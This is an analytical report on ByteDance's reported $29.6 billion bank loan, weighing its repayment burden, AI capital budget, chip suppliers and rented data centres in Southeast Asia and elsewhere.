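| $50 billion (Bloomberg, 2025) | 2.8% | 5.6% | 62% | 124% |
| $42 billion (The Information, 2025) | 3.3% | 6.7% | 74% | 148% |
| $40 billion (first half of 2026, doubled) | 3.5% | 7.0% | 78% | 155% |

Interest is a small burden in every case. Even if ByteDance earned only the $9 billion Lv estimates, interest would take 16% of its profit. Repaying the loan is a much larger burden. At the current rate, this would take all of ByteDance's profit for more than nine months. If profit halved, it would take more than a year and a half, with nothing left for AI.

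If ByteDance set aside a third of the loan each year and paid the interest, it would need about $11.3 billion a year, or 28% of profit at the current rate and 56% if profit halved. With the full extension to five years, the yearly cost would fall to about $7.3 billion, or 18% of current profit. These figures assume that ByteDance borrows the full amount and that its profit arrives as cash, which is doubtful in the next year or two because of its spending on data centres.

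ByteDance also has a $10.8 billion loan from 2024. If it extends that loan to the full five years and doesn't extend the new one, both fall due in 2029. It would then owe $40.4 billion in a single year, about as much as it now earns annually. ByteDance can avoid this by repaying the older loan early or, if the terms allow, by extending the new one.

### Why repayment may depend on new loans

Bank loans are short compared with the life of the assets ByteDance may buy. A data-centre building can last decades, and companies usually expect servers to last five or six years. A project that starts operating in 2028 will have earned back little of its cost by September 2029. Repayment would therefore have to come from ByteDance's existing businesses, mostly advertising and e-commerce, or from another loan.

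ByteDance has refinanced before, using part of its 2024 loan to repay debt from 2021. Many healthy companies do this for years, but they get into trouble if they need a new loan when banks don't want to lend. This could happen to ByteDance if AI spending across the industry turned out to be wasted, because its profits would fall just as banks became less willing to lend. New US sanctions could have a similar effect by stopping American banks from lending.

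The loan's short term protects the banks because they can reassess ByteDance in 2029 and ask for a higher margin, collateral or repayment. Collateral matters much more to a lender that finances a building for 20 years.

ByteDance could also raise money without banks. CapLight, a firm that tracks trades in private companies' shares, values it at $630 billion, as 董 noted. Even at the lower estimate of about $400 billion, debts of $40.4 billion would be about a tenth of the company's value, so ByteDance could repay them by selling investors a small stake. It can also sell businesses. In March 2026 it agreed to sell the games developer Moonton to Saudi Arabia's Savvy Games Group for more than $6 billion, about a fifth of the new loan, 丁 reported. But a crisis that left ByteDance needing the cash would probably also lower its valuation and the price it could get for a business.

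### Who owes the money

ByteDance is a group of companies, and the press has not identified which of them is the borrower or whether any others guarantee the loan. Its parent, ByteDance Ltd., is a Cayman Islands holding company that does most of its business through subsidiaries. Because China restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, ByteDance also controls some of its Chinese operations through contracts rather than ownership, as do other Chinese internet groups with foreign investors.

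A company's creditors have a claim on that company but not automatically on its subsidiaries. If the holding company borrowed alone and the group failed, each subsidiary would first pay its own suppliers, staff and lenders, and only the remainder would go to the holding company and its banks. Lawyers call this structural subordination. Banks can avoid it by getting guarantees from the subsidiaries that hold the money, though a Chinese company's guarantee of foreign debt is subject to Chinese currency rules. Without the loan agreement, outsiders can't tell what claim the lenders have on Douyin's profits.

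Douyin still brings in most of ByteDance's revenue, but the share from abroad grew from about 25% in 2024 to more than 30%, or over $36 billion, in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技. If the overseas businesses earned the group's average margin, they would make about $12 billion a year outside mainland China. That is more than eight times the loan's annual interest, though it would take about two and a half years of such profit to equal the loan itself. ByteDance has not published TikTok's profit, and actual overseas profit may be lower than this estimate because TikTok is spending to expand its online shops.

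For the rest, ByteDance would have to bring money out of China. Its Chinese subsidiaries can pay dividends to a foreign parent from profits left after tax and required reserves. But the payments go through banks that must follow China's currency controls, and the authorities could slow them if they wanted to keep dollars in the country. Foreign lenders could also find it hard to enforce a court judgment in mainland China. Chinese banks supplied nearly two-thirds of the loan, which may help the foreign lenders. Syndicated loan agreements usually require a lender that recovers more than its share to divide the excess with the others, so foreign banks could benefit from what the Chinese banks collect.

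### TikTok's US joint venture

In January 2026 ByteDance sold 80% of TikTok's US data-security business to a joint venture under American control. It kept the company that collects TikTok's US revenue, as 董 explains, so the sale removed much less of the revenue available to repay lenders than the phrase "TikTok's US business" suggests. The effect on profit is less clear, because the public reports don't show what ByteDance pays the venture for its services or how the two divide any profits. In April The Standard relayed a forecast from mainland media that the venture and higher spending on technology would squeeze ByteDance's net margin in the short term.

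The TikTok deal is probably good news for lenders on balance. When banks agreed to the 2024 loan, ByteDance was facing calls to sell all of TikTok's US business, and the deal lets it keep the revenue. In return, ByteDance depends on a company it doesn't control for part of a service that earns dollars. If the deal broke down, ByteDance would lose foreign income, which is the easiest to use for repaying a dollar loan, but Douyin's larger income in China would be unaffected.

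### What the loan agreement might add

Covenants, the promises a borrower makes in a loan agreement, could reduce several of these risks, but ByteDance's are unknown. They often limit debt to three or four times yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. ByteDance's two known loans come to about one year of net profit, so it would probably pass this test easily, even if profit halved. Other covenants restrict the sale of important businesses or let lenders demand repayment if the borrower defaults on another debt.

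Covenants also depend on the borrower's reports. A listed company publishes results that analysts can question, and lenders may see signs of trouble in its share price before the next accounts arrive. ByteDance is unlisted, so its banks rely mostly on what the company gives them. They had committed their money by 19 August, nearly four weeks before the press reported the fall in first-half profit. A borrower would normally share recent results with banks when asking them for $20 billion, but no report shows whether these banks had seen the half-year figures before they made their offers.

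## What ByteDance plans to spend on AI

When ByteDance approached the banks in June 2026, it was considering spending about three times as much on equipment that year as it had planned in December. Press reports first put the 2026 capital budget at about $23 billion, then at $30 billion in early May and up to $70 billion by the end of that month. ByteDance could have paid for the whole $23 billion budget out of profit.

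### How $23 billion became $70 billion

The December figure came from the Financial Times. Chang and Hsiao, in *ByteDance reportedly to increase 2026 capex with major focus on AI chips*, gave it as 160 billion yuan, up from 150 billion in 2025, with 85 billion set aside for AI processors. Cryptopolitan's *ByteDance plans $23 billion AI spending in 2026* (2025) described the budgets as early drafts. The budgets left out the billions of dollars ByteDance spends renting data centres abroad.

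On 9 May, Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, cited two people who put the plan at more than 200 billion yuan. Bloomberg's report on the $70 billion followed 18 days later. The reports differ in how firm the plans were:

| Date of report | Capital spending for 2026 | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) | Early budget |
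| 9 May 2026 | More than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | Raised plan |
| 27 May 2026 | Up to $70 billion | Under discussion |
| 12 November 2026 | Up to $70 billion | Part of the AI strategy |

The increase in May may have been smaller than it looks, because "more than" $30 billion is a minimum and "up to" $70 billion is a maximum, so a budget of $50 billion would fit both reports. But Bloomberg also gave a range of 400 to 500 billion yuan ($59 billion to $74 billion), according to Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026*. If that range is right, even its low end is nearly twice the $30 billion minimum reported in early May.

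Some coverage changed what Bloomberg had reported. Asia Tech Review wrote that ByteDance had "committed" to the increase, but Bloomberg had written only that the company was discussing it. Simonetta, in *ByteDance ready to invest USD 70 billion in data centres and AI*, spread the $70 billion over 2026 and 2027. That is probably a mistake, since Bloomberg's article refers to spending "this year" and the company has discussed a separate $100 billion for 2027. 丁 noted that the 2027 sum depends on the economy and business conditions staying good.

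The size of the increase also depends on what ByteDance spent in 2025, and the reports disagree about that too. The Financial Times figure of 150 billion yuan was worth about $21.5 billion in December, while Asia Tech Review put the year's spending at around $25 billion. The yuan rose in the following months, but that explains less than $1 billion of the gap. The rest could be spending late in the year that the December estimate missed, or non-AI equipment. Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom* gives an older figure of 160 billion yuan for 2025, but that was a 2024 forecast from the brokerage Zheshang Securities.

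On these baselines, $70 billion would be about 2.8 to 3.3 times the 2025 total. Bloomberg's phrase "more than double" better fits the bottom of its range, which weakly suggests that $70 billion was never the most likely outcome.

The newest report on the budget is from 12 November. 观点网's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who described a plan to invest up to $70 billion as central to ByteDance's AI strategy. That sounds firmer than the discussions in May, but $70 billion is still a maximum, and nobody has reported how much ByteDance had spent by 12 November.

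The $100 billion for 2027 is much less certain. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reported that the rating agency Moody's expects capital spending by leading Chinese technology companies to rise from about $140 billion in 2026 to $165 billion in 2027. Going from $70 billion to $100 billion would add $30 billion from ByteDance alone, more than the roughly $25 billion increase Moody's expects for the whole group. If Moody's totals include ByteDance, as they seem to, the agency either doesn't expect the full increase or expects the other companies to cut back.

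### Where the loan fits

The $29.6 billion loan equals about 42% of the $70 billion spending figure for 2026, half of the low end of Bloomberg's range, and almost all of the early May plan. If ByteDance spends $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, the loan equals 17% of the two-year total.

These percentages are not forecasts of how ByteDance will use the money. The company signed the loan in September, when it would have had only about $20 billion of a $70 billion budget left if it spent evenly through the year. It can draw the money later if the agreement allows, or spend it on rent, which is outside the capital budget. It can also use the loan to replace cash it spent on equipment earlier in the year.

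ByteDance has other cash to draw on, above all its profit. The sale of its games studio, Moonton, would cover about a month of spending at the $70 billion rate. The table assumes that profit continues at the pace of the first half of 2026 and arrives as cash:

| Source of cash | Amount | Share of $70 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net profit for 2026 | $40 billion | 57% |
| Sale of Moonton | $6 billion | 9% |
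| The new loan, if fully drawn | $29.6 billion | 42% |
| Total | $75.6 billion | 108% |

Measured against profit, ByteDance would be $24 billion short without the loan, but its cash shortfall would be smaller because depreciation reduces profit without using cash. If everything ByteDance has bought since the start of 2024 lasts five years and its 2026 purchases arrive evenly over the year, depreciation would be about $14 billion and the cash shortfall about $10 billion. ByteDance could probably cover that from savings. Silicon UK put its cash reserve at $50 billion in 2024, although there is no recent figure.

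The loan would matter more in 2027. With the same profit and assumptions, depreciation would rise to about $31 billion, and a $100 billion budget would leave ByteDance roughly $29 billion short. This shortfall nearly matches the size of the loan partly by luck, since every input is a rough estimate. But it makes sense for a company to borrow a year early if it expects to need the money and banks are offering more than it asked for.

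The loan's dollars are most useful for purchases abroad. The Decoder listed a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland among ByteDance's foreign plans. Together they equal nearly 90% of the loan amount, but large projects take years to build, and it is unclear how much of their cost is in the 2026 budget.

### Memory and processors

AI processors accounted for 53% of the December budget. The other 75 billion yuan was for everything else, including buildings, networks and the rest of each server. At the same proportion, a $70 billion budget would include about $37 billion for AI processors, but the proportion has probably changed because memory has become more expensive.

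Servers need memory to hold AI models while they run, and one of Feng's sources named rising memory costs as a reason for the increase in May. Neither source said how much of the increase came from memory costs and how much from ByteDance's growing ambitions. If memory made up a fifth of a server's price and the price of memory doubled, the server would cost 20% more without being any more powerful. The increase of at least 25% in early May might therefore have added little computing power. Higher prices can't explain a further doubling within three weeks, so if ByteDance goes ahead with the later increase, most of it should be for additional machines.

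Choosing processors is harder because the US and Chinese governments both restrict what ByteDance can buy. The best-known processors are made by the US company Nvidia, but the United States bars sales of its most advanced chips to China. In December 2025, Washington agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip. ByteDance planned a trial order of 20,000 H200s at roughly $20,000 each, according to Cryptopolitan. The order would cost about $400 million, or about 3% of the processor budget at the time. But in early May, Beijing had still not cleared Chinese companies to import the H200, Feng reported.

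ByteDance has responded by giving Chinese chips a larger share of the budget. Feng attributed this to political risk and to Beijing's call for companies to buy more domestic semiconductors, but did not say how large the share is. The offshore loan is less relevant to these purchases, since ByteDance can pay Chinese suppliers from its yuan earnings.

Iluvatar CoreX may be the supplier with the most to gain. The Shanghai company designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, and in June Reuters reported that it was in talks with ByteDance. ServerNews' *ByteDance ведёт переговоры о покупке китайских ИИ-ускорителей Iluvatar CoreX и Baidu* (2026), relaying that report, added that Iluvatar would become ByteDance's third large Chinese GPU supplier, after Huawei and Cambricon. Baidu, which competes with ByteDance in chatbots but also designs AI chips, was another possible supplier.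 Analysts quoted in Liu's *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* (2026) also thought Iluvatar was the best placed of the second-tier Chinese chipmakers.

Charlene Chen (2026) described ByteDance's reported plan to buy at least 50,000 Iluvatar chips in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, published ten days after the first report of talks. The chips are for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Training is usually more demanding because thousands of chips have to work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results. A company can therefore use weaker chips for inference and save its best ones for training.

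Chinese chips can also train models. *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026) reported on 5 December on a speech by Zhu Wenjia, who helps lead ByteDance's work on large models. Zhu said the company used Chinese chips to pre-train Seed-OSS, a family of open models from 2025. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Zhu expects the experience with Seed-OSS to help with larger training runs on the next generation of Chinese chips.

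That experience may not carry over well to a much larger model. Seed-OSS has 36 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. 第一财经's *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026) cites foreign media reports that ByteDance is now pre-training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, which would be nearly 280 times as many. No report identifies the chips ByteDance is using for it.

### ByteDance's own chips

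ByteDance is also paying for custom chips called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are designed for a narrow range of work. An ASIC can do that work more cheaply than a general-purpose GPU, but the buyer has to pay for the design first, and the chip may become unsuitable if AI models change. The approach makes sense only for a company that will run similar calculations on a very large number of chips, as ByteDance does.

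Its largest known partner in this is Qualcomm, a US company best known for smartphone chips. Asia Tech Review wrote that Qualcomm announced a deal with an unnamed data-centre customer at the end of April, and that Bloomberg later identified the customer as ByteDance. Simonetta described an agreement to buy millions of chips for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. At the H200's price, the whole processor budget from December would have bought only about 600,000 chips, so Qualcomm's must be much cheaper, or ByteDance must be buying them over several years.

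Qualcomm is also helping with ByteDance's next central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs a server's other software. Wency Chen's *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (2026) reported that ByteDance wants the CPU ready in early 2027 and that Qualcomm is helping it obtain manufacturing capacity. In September, IT之家's *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026) reported that ByteDance was also developing its own inference chip.

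A deal with MediaTek of Taiwan would add another supplier. In October, TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the companies were in advanced talks. ByteDance could become MediaTek's second-largest customer for custom chips, after Google. The companies had not yet completed the deal, and the number of chips was undisclosed.

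Spreading orders in this way protects ByteDance if one supplier runs short or loses permission to sell, but engineers have to adapt software to each type of chip. Several suppliers can also depend on the same scarce parts, such as the packaging substrate, a small layered board that connects a chip to the rest of the server.

*ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) reported that ByteDance was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030. This figure is somewhat doubtful because it exceeds the company's entire processor budget in the December plan, even though a substrate is only one part of a finished chip. Either ByteDance expects to order an enormous number of chips, or the figure includes more than substrates. The reported substrate shortage is easier to believe, because Wang's supply-chain sources described Huawei and other companies competing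 for the same capacity.

ByteDance may therefore find it harder to get the chips than to pay for them. But Logan Wright of Rhodium Group, a research firm, predicted that a lack of finance would probably matter more than chip controls for Chinese AI as a whole in the long run (Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). That may be true of smaller companies such as DeepSeek, whose founder has admitted that it can't afford to train the largest models. It is less convincing for ByteDance, which has large profits and willing lenders. At $100 billion a year, though, money could limit ByteDance too.

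### What the AI products would have to earn

If the equipment in a single $70 billion budget lasts five years, it costs $14 billion a year, before electricity, staff and interest. Rhodium put the annual recurring revenue of all of China's AI models at about $10.7 billion, Stan reported. That revenue would not cover the equipment's yearly cost even if ByteDance earned all of it.

Doubao has many users but is still mostly free. Silicon UK reported that it had nearly 60 million users in November 2024, and by May 2026 Simonetta put the number at over 300 million a month, the most of any chatbot in China. ByteDance was preparing paid subscriptions, which are still uncommon for online services there. If 5% of 300 million users paid $10 a month, subscriptions would bring in $1.8 billion a year, about an eighth of the $14 billion.

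ByteDance also sells its Seed models to other companies through Volcano Engine, its cloud business. It doesn't publish Volcano Engine's revenue, so the best public evidence is usage. Goldman Sachs analysts counted more than 30 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) a day across ByteDance's services in October 2025, compared with 43 trillion at Google, according to Cryptopolitan. In 2024, ByteDance gave a figure of 0.003 yuan per thousand tokens, which Silicon UK treated as a cost. If customers had paid that much for every token, ByteDance would have earned nearly $5 billion a year. Its actual income was almost certainly far lower, because much of the usage came from its own free products.

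Volcano Engine also competes with Alibaba Cloud, which the research firm IDC in October put first in China's market for language models sold as an online service, with a 46.6% share, according to a headline in 第一财经. ByteDance is trying to win more business customers. It recently split up Feishu, its office software unit, and moved the parts into the Doubao and Volcano Engine teams. Chief executive Liang Rubo told staff in August that more than 90% of new Feishu customers also buy its AI products, 丁 reported.

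ByteDance's technology is strongest in video generation. IT之家 described its Seedance model as among the world leaders and cited a person saying ByteDance hoped the model's popularity would bring in more AI and cloud revenue. A May news item on DoNews' *字节跳动* page credited Seedance with more than 80% of the market, but the headline referred to 80% of the computing power used for AI video generation. Video takes a lot of computing, so a high share of computing power indicates heavy use and high costs but is weak evidence of income.

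The spending is most likely to pay off through ByteDance's existing businesses. GMT Eight's *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* (2026) lists advertising and recommendation systems among the things the company is trying to defend. At the pace of the first half of 2026, ByteDance's revenue is about $240 billion a year. A 6% increase from better recommendations and advertising would add about $14 billion before extra costs, more than Rhodium's total for all Chinese AI models. But outsiders would have trouble telling how much of the increase came from AI, and ByteDance might have achieved part of it anyway.

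### Accepting a lag in language models

At an internal meeting on 6 August, Liang told staff that ByteDance would keep developing its own language models, accept being behind in the short term and keep working on long-term improvement, according to 丁. He also said that AI was becoming useful for office work faster than he had expected, which made business customers more important.

ByteDance has chosen not to use distillation to catch up sooner. In distillation, developers train a model on the output of a stronger one, which can improve it within months. Zhu said in his December speech that this would make it hard for ByteDance to tell whether its own pre-training was any good. He also expects distillation to become less useful as leading models do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. He said that because ByteDance wants to train the largest models it can, it has not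 invested in any other company that develops general-purpose models.

Zhu admitted that ByteDance is well behind the leading laboratories, partly because it has less training data. He cited industry guesses that those laboratories use close to 200 trillion tokens in pre-training, several times as many as Chinese companies use. Perhaps half of the leading laboratories' data is synthetic, meaning that AI models wrote it. Zhu estimated that a developer might have to generate 1,000 trillion tokens to get 100 trillion worth keeping. Generating that much text takes many chips, so closing the data gap would also use part of the capital budget.

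观点网 reported that ByteDance's co-founder Zhang Yiming described a much wider gap at a recent staff meeting, saying that Seed's training data was several orders of magnitude smaller than the leaders'. Taken literally, that would mean at most 2 trillion tokens, no more than Meta used for Llama 2 in 2023. Zhu's account is more believable, and he gave it in public under his own name.

Zhang also told staff that ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, but not before 2029 or 2030. Without an extension, the bank loan falls due in 2029, possibly before the company's language models have caught up.

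## How ByteDance rents data centres outside China

A source told Reuters in September that the loan would fund projects outside China, and that ByteDance is the offtaker for many of the data centres under construction in Southeast Asia. An offtaker is a customer that contracts in advance to buy a set amount of what a project will produce. The term is common in mining and energy, where a mine or wind farm often can't get a loan until someone has agreed to buy its output. A data centre sells capacity, which the industry measures in megawatts (MW) because electricity and cooling limit how many servers a building can hold.

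If the source is right, the $29.6 billion will probably pay for few buildings. Developers borrow separately to construct the data centres, so most of ByteDance's money would go on rent and the servers inside.

### From a signed tenant to a running data centre

DayOne, a Singapore company that began as the international arm of the Chinese data-centre group GDS, is the best documented of ByteDance's landlords. It filed a prospectus for a US share sale in October, which the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarised in *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026). One customer accounted for nearly 70% of DayOne's revenue in both 2025 and the first half of 2026. DayOne did not name the customer, but people who spoke to The Information identified it as ByteDance.

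DayOne finds land and a power supply, then signs a tenant, usually for 10 to 15 years. The contract is "take-or-pay", meaning the tenant pays for all the capacity it reserved, whether or not it uses it. If ByteDance left half of its space idle, only its electricity bill would fall, because DayOne generally charges tenants for the power they use.

That promise makes it much easier for the developer to borrow, because ten years of payments from a company that earns about $40 billion a year are much safer collateral than an empty building in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Data Centre Projects in Asia* (2025) describes "bankability", a project's ability to attract loans, as a central concern for developers and lenders in the region. *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that seven banks lent DayOne another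 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) for its Johor sites in October, doubling the total to 30 billion.

Smaller developers may get less time to repay. Bloomberg's *Chinese Data Center Firm Zdata Seeks $500 Million Private Loan* (2025) described a loan of two to three years for a project in Johor. ByteDance is a Zdata client, though Bloomberg did not link it to that project. A developer with a loan that short would have to refinance long before a typical tenancy ended.

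DayOne assembles its data centres from factory-made modules and delivers them in 8.5 to 12 months, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. A whole campus takes longer. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), an estimate based partly on satellite images, dates the start of land clearing at DayOne's main Johor campus to June 2023. The part of the campus that Epoch AI tracks had 50 MW running by the end of 2024, 240 MW by January 2026 and 473 MW by October.

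DayOne's tenants install and run their own servers, so ByteDance would normally own the chips and DayOne the building. But ByteDance also rents chips from "neoclouds", young cloud companies that specialise in AI hardware. Reuters' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* relayed a March Wall Street Journal report on one of them, Aolani Cloud. Aolani planned to buy about 500 Nvidia systems with some 36,000 B200 chips and install them in Malaysia for ByteDance, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion.

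Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware at the time. It is hard to see how the company could raise 25 times that without a firm commitment from ByteDance, so ByteDance probably bears much of the cost if those chips stand idle. Neither company has published the contract.

### What happens if the tenant leaves

DayOne recently lost a much smaller tenant. In late November it told lenders that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a unit of the Singapore company Megaspeed, after the US put Speedmatrix on a trade blacklist. ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) put the capacity at 18 MW. In such a case the landlord keeps the building and can look for another customer, but it still has to pay its lenders while the space earns no rent.

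DayOne can absorb the loss of 18 MW, which is less than 3% of the 666 MW it was billing for at the end of June. Losing ByteDance would threaten the company. *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑) gives DayOne's borrowings as $4.4 billion, and without ByteDance it would have to service that debt with less than a third of its revenue. The take-or-pay clause should prevent ByteDance from leaving suddenly for commercial reasons, but it may not help if a government makes the tenancy illegal. The terms covering this are not public.

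Some banks may therefore be exposed to ByteDance twice, once through its own loan and once through a landlord that depends on its rent.

ByteDance depends on DayOne too. In the first half of 2026 DayOne spent $3.11 billion on land, construction and equipment, more than six times its revenue, while its operations brought in only $14 million of cash, according to 金融界's *DayOne拟登陆纳斯达克最高募资50亿美元，字节跳动贡献其近七成收入* (2026). Investors and lenders have to supply the rest. DayOne had hoped to raise up to $5 billion from its share sale but has put it on hold. If DayOne can't replace that money, some of ByteDance's buildings could be late, and a take-or-pay contract wouldn't give ByteDance anywhere else to put its servers.

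### Why rent stays out of the capital budget

The price of a server that ByteDance buys counts as capital expenditure because the server is an asset. Accountants usually treat payments for space in another company's building as a running cost, like wages, because ByteDance gets nothing it can keep or sell. DayOne collects its fees under long-term service contracts, which is consistent with this treatment.

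If a contract this long gives a company control of a specific building or hall, international accounting rules (IFRS) require the company to record the future rent as a debt, with a matching asset. The company then reports depreciation and interest instead of rent. Even so, most companies leave such leases out of their capital budgets because they haven't bought anything. Some, including Microsoft, include certain leases in the capital spending they report. ByteDance's December budget excluded rent for foreign data centres, and the $70 billion figure probably excludes it too.

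By September ByteDance had committed to rent 838 MW from DayOne, 智东西 reported. DayOne's revenue in the first half of the year was equivalent to about $1.5 million a year for each of the 666 MW it was billing for at the end of June. At that rate, 838 MW would cost ByteDance about $1.3 billion a year, or $13 billion to $19 billion over 10 to 15 years. The true rate is probably somewhat higher because DayOne was billing for less capacity earlier in the half, but the revenue may include electricity as well as rent.

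An example shows how much the choice between owning and renting can change the budget. Suppose ByteDance wants 100 MW of AI computing for five years. Epoch AI estimates that the 473 MW at Nusajaya cost $17.9 billion including chips, or about $38 million per megawatt. Assume that the building accounts for $10 million per megawatt, roughly the cost of a DayOne campus in Lahti, Finland. *DayOne Data Centers Fuels Hyperscale AI Expansion with $2 Billion Boost*, from the investor-data site Parsers VC, put that campus at €1.2 billion for 120 MW. ByteDance's 100 MW would then need a $1 billion building and $2.8 billion of servers.

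Renting the building at DayOne's rate would cost $150 million a year. If a neocloud charged a quarter of the servers' price each year, renting them would cost another $700 million a year. The neocloud would earn a return of about 8% if the servers were worthless after five years.

| Over five years | Own both | Rent building, own servers | Rent both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital expenditure | $3.80 billion | $2.80 billion | $0 |
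| Rent | $0 | $0.75 billion | $4.25 billion |
| Total paid | $3.80 billion | $3.55 billion | $4.25 billion |
| Left at the end | A usable building | Old servers | Nothing |

The table leaves out staff, interest and any electricity not included in the rent. ByteDance gets the same computing in every column, but its capital budget ranges from $3.8 billion to zero. Renting only the building looks cheapest because the table covers only five years. Over a 10-year contract, the rent would total $1.5 billion, more than the cost of the building.

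Servers make up almost three-quarters of the cost, so whether ByteDance buys or rents them matters most, and buying them is where the bank loan is most useful. If ByteDance borrowed $2.8 billion for the servers at 4.68%, the rate used earlier, and repaid it in equal yearly instalments over five years, it would pay about $400 million in interest. Renting them from the neocloud would cost $700 million more than their price. ByteDance can borrow more cheaply than a small cloud company, so it should prefer to own its chips wherever the law allows. On these assumptions, the full $29.6 billion would buy the servers for a little over 1,000 MW.

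### Where the sites are

ByteDance publishes no list of its data centres. The trade publication DCD compiled one, which Bianews relayed in October, and reports on individual landlords add some of the sizes:

| Place | Operator | Reported size | Status | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malaysia, Thailand and Finland | DayOne | 838 MW in total | Partly in use | Video and online shopping |
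| Johor, Malaysia | Bridge Data Centres | – | ByteDance is the main tenant | – |
| Malaysia | Aolani | 36,000 chips, over $2.5 billion | Planned in March 2026 | AI |
| Norway | Nscale | 2,304 chips | Rented | AI |
| Norway | Green Mountain | – | Rented | TikTok |
| Finland | Hyperco | – | Working together | Probably TikTok |
| Texas | Oracle | – | In use | TikTok |
| Ceará, Brazil | – | 200 MW at first, later almost 1,000 MW | Under construction | – |

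Malaysia is the centre of this network. Mingtiandi, an Asian property news site, reported that Malaysia is DayOne's largest market in the region, with more than 28 billion ringgit ($6.95 billion) of investment committed by the end of 2026. Bridge's ByteDance campus there is called MY06. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reported that Aolani had signed letters of intent for another 500 MW in Malaysia, to start operating in the second half of 2027, on top of about 80 MW it committed to in 2026. If each system draws 130 kilowatts, the 36,000 chips for ByteDance would need about 65 MW, so they could take up most of the 80 MW. Aolani has not named the customers for the other 500 MW, and letters of intent usually aren't binding.

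In Thailand, ByteDance has the $25 billion project mentioned earlier and rents space from DayOne, which is building a campus in Chonburi meant to reach 1,000 MW. It is unclear whether the project and the rented space overlap. At Nusajaya's cost per megawatt, $25 billion would pay for about 660 MW of AI computing.

It is doubtful that ByteDance rents data centres in Indonesia. DayOne has data centres on the island of Batam and is planning a 360 MW AI campus there with the Australian company Firmus. But the 838 MW that ByteDance has agreed to rent is in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, and DCD's list includes no ByteDance site in Indonesia. The list mentions only plans for Australia.

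The largest single site is a campus in Ceará, Brazil. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) puts its cost at an estimated $39 billion. That is about $39 million per megawatt at full size, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Nusajaya. A building alone would cost far less, so the figure very likely includes expensive servers. ByteDance may pay for the servers even if another company owns the campus.

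### ByteDance's capacity in China

ByteDance also rents data centres in China, on a much larger scale. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that ByteDance accounts for about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity. The study tracked more than 1,000 data centres with a combined capacity of over 24,000 MW, which would give ByteDance nearly 5,000 MW, almost all of it rented. That is about six times what it has agreed to rent from DayOne.

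The estimate covers capacity that landlords have delivered, some of which may not have servers yet. It also depends on the total for the whole country, and Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of that total differ by a factor of 15. Their building-by-building count is probably better than most, but ByteDance discloses nothing that could confirm it.

ByteDance builds some of its own data centres in China. The South China Morning Post described a $614 million project with 15,604 server cabinets of 12 kilowatts each, or about 187 MW. That cost, $3.3 million per megawatt, is too low to include AI chips and is only a third of the building cost assumed in the worked example. The foreign sites look expensive by comparison, but ByteDance needs them to serve foreign users and to use chips it can't import into China.

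Everlyn and colleagues expect the capacity that large Chinese technology companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4,000 MW, which implies that they lease about 2,000 MW now. ByteDance's 838 MW from DayOne would be a large part of that, although some of it is still under construction.

### How much of it is for AI

Most of ByteDance's known foreign capacity seems to serve TikTok. According to 智东西, the company uses the space it rents from DayOne for video services and online shopping orders. 金融界's *字节御用数据中心，要IPO了* (2026) also attributes DayOne's rise to large orders from TikTok. The European and Texan sites store and deliver videos near the people who watch them, which ByteDance would need to do even without an AI boom.

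The capacity that ByteDance rents by the chip is the most clearly intended for AI. It planned to use the Aolani chips for AI research and for customers outside China. In Norway, ByteDance rented 2,304 B200 chips from the British neocloud Nscale and accounted for nearly 75% of Nscale's 2025 sales, according to a Financial Times report cited by Dina (2026) in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*. Together the two deals cover about 38,000 chips, which would draw roughly 70 MW, less than a tenth of the DayOne commitment.

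That comparison understates the role of AI, perhaps by a lot. Everlyn and colleagues note that their leasing figures exclude the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that Chinese technology companies rent from Western cloud providers. ByteDance's share is not public, but even 100,000 chips would need about 180 MW. Oracle, which hosts TikTok in Texas, is DayOne's second-largest customer and accounts for about 15% of its revenue. Some of the space it leases from DayOne could hold chips that it rents to ByteDance, though there is no direct evidence of this.

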